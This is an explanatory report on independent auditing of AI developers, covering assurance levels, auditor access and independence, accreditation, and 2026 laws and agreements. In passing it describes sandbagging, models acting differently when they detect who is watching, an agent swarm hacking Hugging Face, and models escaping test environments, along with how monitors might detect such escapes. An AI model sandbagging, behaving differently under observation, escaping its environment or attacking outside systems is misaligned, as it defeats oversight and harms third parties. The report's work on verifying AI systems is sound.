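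At AAL-3, the auditor accounts for all major uses of computing power and would probably notice a large secret run, unless the company had tampered with the monitoring. At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-resourced company may be trying to cheat, so they check the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report unaccounted-for computing power. These audits are modelled on the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think they may one day be needed for an agreement between the United States and China.

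They say in their summary that AAL-4 auditors can rule out materially significant deception. Their detailed description is more cautious and more believable. They accept there that a completely new method of evasion could still succeed, and that no verification system gives an absolute guarantee. Some of the most serious acts also leave little trace. An employee who copies a model onto a USB stick uses almost no computing power, so an auditor who tracks computing power would not notice.

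Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches. They want research on audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until there are results, a higher level shows that the auditor had better opportunities to find a problem, but nobody can say how much more often the conclusion is right.

### From querying a model to reading the records

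The simplest form of access, called black-box access, lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough to prove a fault exists and to estimate how often it occurs among inputs like those tried. An auditor of the ranking tool could run the paired-CV test this way.

A company can give an auditor more than the model's answers without giving access to the model's internals. It can share the model's written reasoning and the scores the model gives to possible next words, or switch off the safety filters so the auditor can test how much harm the model could do if they failed. But querying a model does not reveal whether the test questions were in its training data.

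Partial, or grey-box, access lets auditors see some of what happens inside the model as it works, along with samples of the company's logs. They can use this to investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. They can also rerun some of the company's own tests and conclude that staff carried them out as described, though this conclusion covers only the sample they checked.

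An auditor with full access, also called white-box access, can examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the training data, and any record or decision. An auditor of the ranking tool could search its training data for the 300 test applications. At a frontier developer, only this level of access would support a conclusion about the whole company.

Auditors may need more than documents. In Krywko's September 2026 news article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The comparison is exaggerated, but an employee can tell an auditor which few documents matter. Chiodo says he has audited around 30 AI companies, so he has a professional interest in the question.

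If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about what it is withholding. Under international auditing standards, an accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. This milder rule seems fairer to a small developer that has simply kept poor records, provided the auditor reports what they could not see.

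### Protecting secrets on both sides

A frontier developer has good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access, because a competitor or a foreign government could use a stolen model. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, and often let a "clean team" see confidential information on condition that its members stay out of business decisions. AI developers could have auditors work on monitored computers, and could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. Dividing the material limits what any one person can leak, but also makes it harder for anyone to notice a problem that spans two parts of the company.

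Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them, and later scores will then mean little. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip in which a test can run without the auditor seeing the model or the company seeing the test. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this, but as of January 2026 only with small models that were not in commercial use.

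Zero-knowledge proofs, a method from cryptography, go further by allowing a company to prove a specific statement about private data without revealing the data. The ranking tool's developer might one day prove that the retailer is using the exact version that the auditor examined. The method only works for statements specified in advance, so it cannot replace an auditor looking for unexpected problems. It is also still too slow for large-scale use.

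### What auditors have tried in 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later measurement of acceleration at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 in its length and its access to staff and records. It did not fully match AAL-2, partly because METR did not test the unreleased models.

OpenAI has started a larger pilot. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, a way of settling disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

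In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He also argues that the pilot falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

Within three weeks, one of the assessors, Apollo, had complained in public. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo was to send six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

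If Apollo is right, even a flawless assessment would leave the rest of the training unexamined. Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the dispute, but it is mildly reassuring about Apollo's independence that it could complain openly. Reports from such projects would be easier to judge if they gave both the scope the assessors asked for and the scope they got.

### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

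An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. Some accounting rules treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. To stay below 15%, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients, even if they all paid the same fee, and there are few such developers.

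An unpaid assessor, as METR was at Anthropic, has a similar problem, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

The easiest remedy is disclosure. If the audit firm states that the developer provides 40% of its income, the retailer can treat the report with more caution. But the retailer can't work out how much more, and the firm still depends on that income.

Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight from a company to the team that audits it, or vice versa. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer or protect former colleagues, but they also exclude some of the people who know most about how the systems work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. As a compromise, they suggested that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.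 Many experts also own shares in AI companies, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private.

A more thorough remedy is for somebody else to pay, as Brundage and colleagues would require from AAL-3 upwards. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

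The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that the source of payment alone made the difference. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model, so repeat measurements may deter dishonest pollution auditors more effectively than dishonest AI auditors.

If someone other than the audited company pays for an audit, it matters who. Brundage and colleagues favour serious study of insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares about the losses it has to cover, and a rejected applicant who never learns why the tool ranked them low, and never sues, costs it nothing. A levy on the whole industry would avoid this problem, but companies might then try to influence whoever spends the money. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular funding model because there is so little evidence about which works.

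### Accrediting the auditors

An outsider who cannot judge an auditor's work might rely on another body to do so. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of all management systems and forbids them to sell advice on those systems. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires a certifier to show that its auditors understand AI and that it allows enough time for each audit.

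Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In Britain, UKAS, the national accreditation service, does this, and it has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. The developer still chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier pays UKAS. But a certifier that passed every developer would risk losing its accreditation, and UKAS has little to gain from any one developer's success.

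This arrangement makes it more likely that the auditor was competent, but the certificate covers only the developer's management system, not the ranking tool.

The main argument against accreditation is that it can protect established firms. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) warns that overly strict requirements could keep out start-ups with better techniques. Avani Desai argues for stricter rules in *Schellman CEO* (2026), objecting that the White House accord on AI calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but the objection is sound, and Desai accepts that smaller developers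 must be able to afford the process.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the United States set up to oversee financial auditors after Enron collapsed. It would inspect audits, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat them with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. Such a body needs legislation, which takes time. The industry it oversees may also come to influence it, so Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders significant representation on its board. Oversight can still fail, as it did in Germany, which already had a public body overseeing auditors when Wirecard collapsed in 2020.

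Making audits too valuable to the companies is also dangerous. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, three researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warn that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company that passed a superficial audit might gain broad protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues think this arrangement would leave almost everyone worse off.

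### Why Britain chose to certify people first

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government described a market in which the quality of AI assurance was hard to judge. Certificates in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could cause harm.

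It considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting firms. Certified processes would make one firm's bias audit more like another's, so buyers would know what to expect. But certification is slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Certifying a process could also suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't, and would make it harder for firms to change the method later.

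Accreditation could give firms a recognised mark of quality and help them sell abroad. But an accreditation body needs standards to judge firms against, and there are still few for AI.

The government therefore decided to focus first on assessors. An assessor who understands both machine learning and the law can adopt a better test when one appears, whereas changing a certified process requires a new approval. Even so, the government thought it was too early to make assessment a regulated profession like dentistry, because nobody had settled which skills the work requires. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

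This order was reasonable because training people does not commit anyone to a method that may soon be out of date. But none of the three options changes who pays the assessor. A highly qualified assessor may still depend on a single client or fail to get the developer's training data.

### When a conclusion expires

The ranking tool's developer releases 40 versions a year, so a report on one version is out of date within about nine days unless the auditor can show that the next version is the same in every way that matters. A report on the release process can stay useful for longer, because the process changes more slowly.

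Many schemes follow a fixed timetable. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* call for independent audits at least once a year, covering any material changes. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that retests AI agents every quarter. Quarterly tests of the ranking tool would examine at most four of the year's 40 versions.

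Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements must apply for a change to its certificate.

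A material change is hard to define. If every small correction cancels the certificate, the developer will spend all its time on reviews or stop making corrections. If only a new language model counts as material, the developer could remove a safety filter and keep the certificate. There is no agreed threshold for a change in what a model can do.

Monitoring can detect changes that the developer does not announce. The retailer could submit the same 100 applications every night and check whether their scores have moved, after first measuring how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. If an update affected one application in 50, there would be about an 87% chance that the test included at least one affected application. If it affected only one in 1,000, the chance would be less than 10%. Nightly tests are therefore a good way to notice that the developer has replaced the model, but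 they would probably miss a rare new fault.

### Whether auditors can keep pace

This became a public argument in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact some information for reasons such as security, but not because a finding was unfavourable.

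In Krywko's article, Chiodo calls the proposal extremely naive, because auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will make friends there and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who also directs a consultancy, says the arrangement is likely to lead to "cultural capture", and expects the company to choose what to redact for political and commercial reasons.

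Other industries have found ways to reduce this risk. American nuclear inspectors work full-time at the power stations they inspect, but the regulator employs them and generally moves them on within seven years. Evaluators whom Anthropic invited in would not work for a regulator. The difference suggests that embedding can work if someone other than the company controls the evaluators' jobs.

In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. They tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they matter for embedded auditors, whom a model might treat as employees. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

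Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does in real use, when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that this does not help auditors anticipate problems. Chiodo's criticism of tests and Steinhardt's criticism of sampling are both right, so auditors will probably need to use both methods.

Evidence is also accumulating faster than people can read it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. Someone who read one file fragment a minute, eight hours a day, would need about ten working years to read the message board alone. METR used AI to read the material, at a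 cost of roughly $400,000, and acknowledged in its report that its AI agents were often unreliable.

Auditors can check an AI reader as they would a human one, by planting passages that it ought to find. If it finds 45 out of 50, it probably misses about one in ten passages of that kind. It may miss a much larger share of passages that a model wrote to avoid attention, and an AI reader that resembles the model under investigation may share its blind spots. Auditors who rely on AI readers should therefore report how they checked them and how much of the evidence a person read.

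## What the laws and agreements of 2026 ask for

The retailer can write audit terms into its contract with the developer, but people who have no contract with an AI company depend on what governments require and what companies have publicly promised. Three American states now have laws on frontier developers, six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and the European Union's AI Act covers particular uses of AI, including hiring. The accord provides for an outside auditor, but Illinois's is the only one of the three state laws that does.

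| Instrument | Subject | Criteria | Examiner | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 | A large frontier developer's management of catastrophic risk, and its internal controls | Duties in one section of the Act, and the developer's own framework | An independent third party | A summary and a redacted report |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | No required audit | The developer's own framework | The developer, with the state able to act on violations | The framework, and a report on each new model |
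| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No required audit | The developer's own framework | As in California | The framework |
| White House accord, auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Whether a company's internal controls work | Each company's minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 | An external auditor or evaluator | No publication required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A system and its developer's quality management | The Act's requirements, with technical standards still in preparation | Usually the developer, sometimes an approved outside body | A declaration of conformity and a database entry |

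The three state laws deal with catastrophic risk, so they would not cover the ranking tool. In Illinois, catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The laws might still cover the company that built the language model inside the tool.

### What the Illinois auditor has to check

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require independent audits of such companies.

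Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines compliance with Section 10 alone. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false statements about these risks. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so a late incident report would matter to the auditor only if the developer's framework had promised a prompt one. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations.

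The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. Readers need this information to judge an audit, but the Act does not define "substantially" or "material", or require the auditor to choose between limited and reasonable assurance.

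The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require auditors to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without copies will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and say what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive a redacted copy. The Act does not clearly entitle them to an unredacted one, but another section exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected them to see some.

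A developer must have a framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. An auditor who started that day would have no record of how well staff had followed the framework that Illinois requires. But the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Levi and colleagues note, and the other duties in Section 10 have no later starting date. The auditor could therefore examine a year of the developer's reports on new models, its risk summaries to the state and its public statements.

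### Which auditing standards exist

The Illinois General Assembly requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean a set of rules for auditing financial statements. They require an auditor to be independent and competent, plan the work, gather enough evidence and report clearly. They do not cover how to test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, or how many attempts a tester should make before concluding that it could not.

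Some other standards come closer. An auditor could use ISAE 3000 and the ISO standards on management systems to check competently whether a developer's staff followed its framework, but none of them specifies which tests a frontier model should pass. Desai describes quarterly tests of AI agents that come with SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as security. Neither the tests nor the examinations are aimed at how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers but call them preliminary. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard defined what a rigorous audit involves.

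The phrase in the Act therefore gives clearer guidance on how an auditor should behave than on how much evidence is enough. The developer chooses the auditor, and could pick one who reads its test reports or one who reruns the tests. Either auditor could say they had followed accepted standards.

The requirement for competence is also loose. An audit firm needs experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so a firm that had hired one or two specialists might qualify. In Krywko's article, Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Few firms could meet that stricter test.

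The penalties give a developer little reason to pay for a more thorough audit. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest companies the law covers have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least about $1 million. A developer that wants a thorough audit will probably want it to reassure customers, insurers or investors.

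### How an unsafe model could pass

The developer writes the auditor's most important criteria. Section 10 requires a framework with thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer set them. Suppose two developers each find that their model gives expert help with a biological weapon in 7% of test attempts. The first developer's framework forbids release above 5%, and the second's above 20%. If both release their models, the auditors will report a material deviation at the first company and compliance at the second.

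An audit of this kind can establish that a developer did what it promised, but the auditor has no criterion for judging whether the promise was strict enough to make the model safe.

The law also gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so one that promises to "consider test results carefully" runs less risk than one that commits to a figure.

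The ban on false statements partly closes this gap. It is part of Section 10, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk are true. If the second developer had announced that its model could not help with weapons, the 7% result would contradict it. But the ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer can avoid most of the risk of breaking it by making few definite claims.

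Supporters of such laws can reply that a public framework is open to criticism and can be tightened. Anyone comparing the two frameworks would see that the second developer tolerates four times the rate the first does, and could ask why. If the second developer later raised its threshold to 30%, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders could argue about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for accelerating research, but only because the company had published one. The audit makes such criticism useful, because tightening a framework does no good if staff ignore it.

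This is a good reply, but it only works if somebody can act on the criticism. The Act gives Illinois officials no power to reject a framework for being too weak. From 2029 they must report every year and can recommend changes to the law. A developer may also redact its framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If it redacts the thresholds, outsiders cannot see the figures they most need to compare.

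### Disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Neither law requires them to hire an auditor. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a report by The Paypers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

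Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain California's reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say.

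This arrangement is much further along in trusting developers' reports than in verifying them. Suppose a developer reports that it ran 3,000 tests for dangerous capabilities when it ran only 300. An employee might tell the authorities, or an incident might prompt an investigation, but no outsider routinely compares the published figure with the test log, as an auditor would.

Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be California's last law on the subject and that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models. They hope California's experience will guide other governments. They disclose that two people who worked on or advised the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

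There is still a case for starting with disclosure. If a state had required audits in 2026, before anyone agreed on what they should involve, companies might have bought superficial ones and advertised the results. Disclosure under California's SB 53 also gives later auditors a record to work from. By January 2028, an auditor in Illinois should be able to read two years of a developer's published frameworks and see whether its thresholds became stricter or looser as its models improved.

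### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and are meant to stop them from breaking into technical systems.
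- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers resemble the way large companies supervise their accounts, except that nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. It quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that the public should put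 so much faith in self-policing.

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after its AI task force met the companies. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

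Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract. In January, its board committee might also review compliance with standards that staff had finished writing that same week, before the auditor had examined anything.

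The White House statement is also ambiguous about the auditor's job. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked. In December the White House gave the internal team and the auditor the same purpose, "to monitor model safety", which could mean that the auditor would monitor the models directly. An auditor who monitors models every day is operating one of the controls, so somebody else would have to assess that control.

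### What an auditor can do before the standards exist

An auditor hired on 31 December will have a month without minimum standards. The auditor could use that time to agree which models the work covers, which records and staff the auditor can see, and what the auditor may publish. A starting point is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed eleven days before the accord. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the access they were given, and have no other significant business with the company. They also want each company to invite several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The accord's four layers include none of this, so an auditor has to negotiate for it.

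Some criteria already exist. A developer covered by SB 53 should have a published framework, and an auditor could begin by checking whether staff follow it. An auditor can also check a few of the accord's promises without further detail, for example by confirming that the internal team exists and that the board committee is independent of management.

The auditor could also test the controls without a pass mark. Models at three of the six companies have reached beyond their test environments, so the auditor might stage 20 such escapes and count how many the company's monitoring detects. If it detects 18, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The standards would have to define what rate is good enough, but the board could act on the result straight away. In CDEI's terms this is risk assurance, and the auditor should not present it as a finding of compliance.

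A company that tests its monitoring before setting a minimum standard may raise the suspicion that it chose a standard it knew it would meet. For example, it may learn in early January that its monitoring catches 18 escapes in 20, set the minimum at 80%, and announce in February that an independent auditor has found it compliant. The company could avoid the suspicion by publishing its reasons for the figure, or by setting the figure before it sees the result.

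The company should decide for itself what its standards require, even if it is tempted to ask the auditor to draft them. Desai warns that a firm that helped design the controls under review may not be objective about them. The auditor can safely point out that a draft standard is too vague to test.

The companies have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Common standards would at least prevent two companies with the same test results from getting opposite findings. But the companies would be agreeing on the criteria for their own audits, and each would have a reason to prefer standards it already meets.

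### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from how a system is used. It lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including filtering job applications. A developer who wants to sell the ranking tool in the EU will have to show through a conformity assessment that the tool meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

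For a hiring tool, the developer carries out this assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the requirements, examines the tool's technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database. In ISO's terms, this is a first-party check, but authorities can ask for the documents and fine a developer whose declaration was wrong.

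Outside bodies have a smaller role. Governments designate organisations called notified bodies to assess certain products. A notified body must assess a system that identifies people by their faces or other physical features if the developer has not fully applied the recognised technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that existing law requires for the product, which often involves a notified body.

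This arrangement covers more than New York City's hiring law, but the checking is less independent. The city requires an independent auditor but asks for only a few ratios. The EU requires the developer to consider the data, the design and how recruiters supervise the tool, so someone who works for the developer should ask whether recruiters read beyond the twentieth name.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make such requirements more precise, and a developer who follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Work on the standards has run late. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for hiring tools and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review,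 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Because the criteria were missing, the EU delayed the assessments until the standards were likely to be ready, which leaves applicants without this protection for another 16 months. The White House accord instead brings in auditors before the criteria are ready.

A developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended use. For a tool with 40 releases a year, the number of repeat assessments will depend largely on how many changes the developer can describe in advance. The developer could easily plan for correcting how the tool reads dates, but not for replacing its language model with one that does not yet exist.

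The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but do not need a conformity assessment for the model itself.

### Practices that could become standards

Some of the missing criteria may come from professional model testers. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, for free, which makes it easier for two assessors to run the same test in the same way. In 2025 it published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve before gathering evidence that they achieve it, which would make it harder to choose a standard that fits the result.

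The institute's research also suggests what a standard for reporting tests might contain. The institute found that an agent's measured ability depends on the computing power allowed, which is a reason to require every report to state that amount. Its investigation of the July incident is a reason to require testers to record how often a model's output stated that the model was being tested. An auditor could check both requirements in the logs.

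None of this is legally binding, but a practice can gain legal force indirectly. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow best practices and developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate international standards and industry-wide best practices. If most assessors adopted the institute's methods, a developer or auditor who ignored them would have to explain why.

### Proposals before the US Congress

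Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December, none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

The federal proposals differ most over the criteria for assessments and who carries them out. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an assessment under it could face the same difficulty as an Illinois audit. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so officials would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would not depend on the company for their jobs, but most of the draft's measures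 would not start for 18 months.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier draft from June, grouped independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection. Agreement does not look close. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

A federal law could replace the state audits without overriding them. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that state officials have designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must include comparable rules on incident reporting and require independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. The White House accord could not qualify in its present form because none of its four layers contains rules for reporting incidents.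 A federal substitute would also have to go further than the Illinois audit in one respect, since Illinois does not require auditors to check whether developers reported incidents on time.
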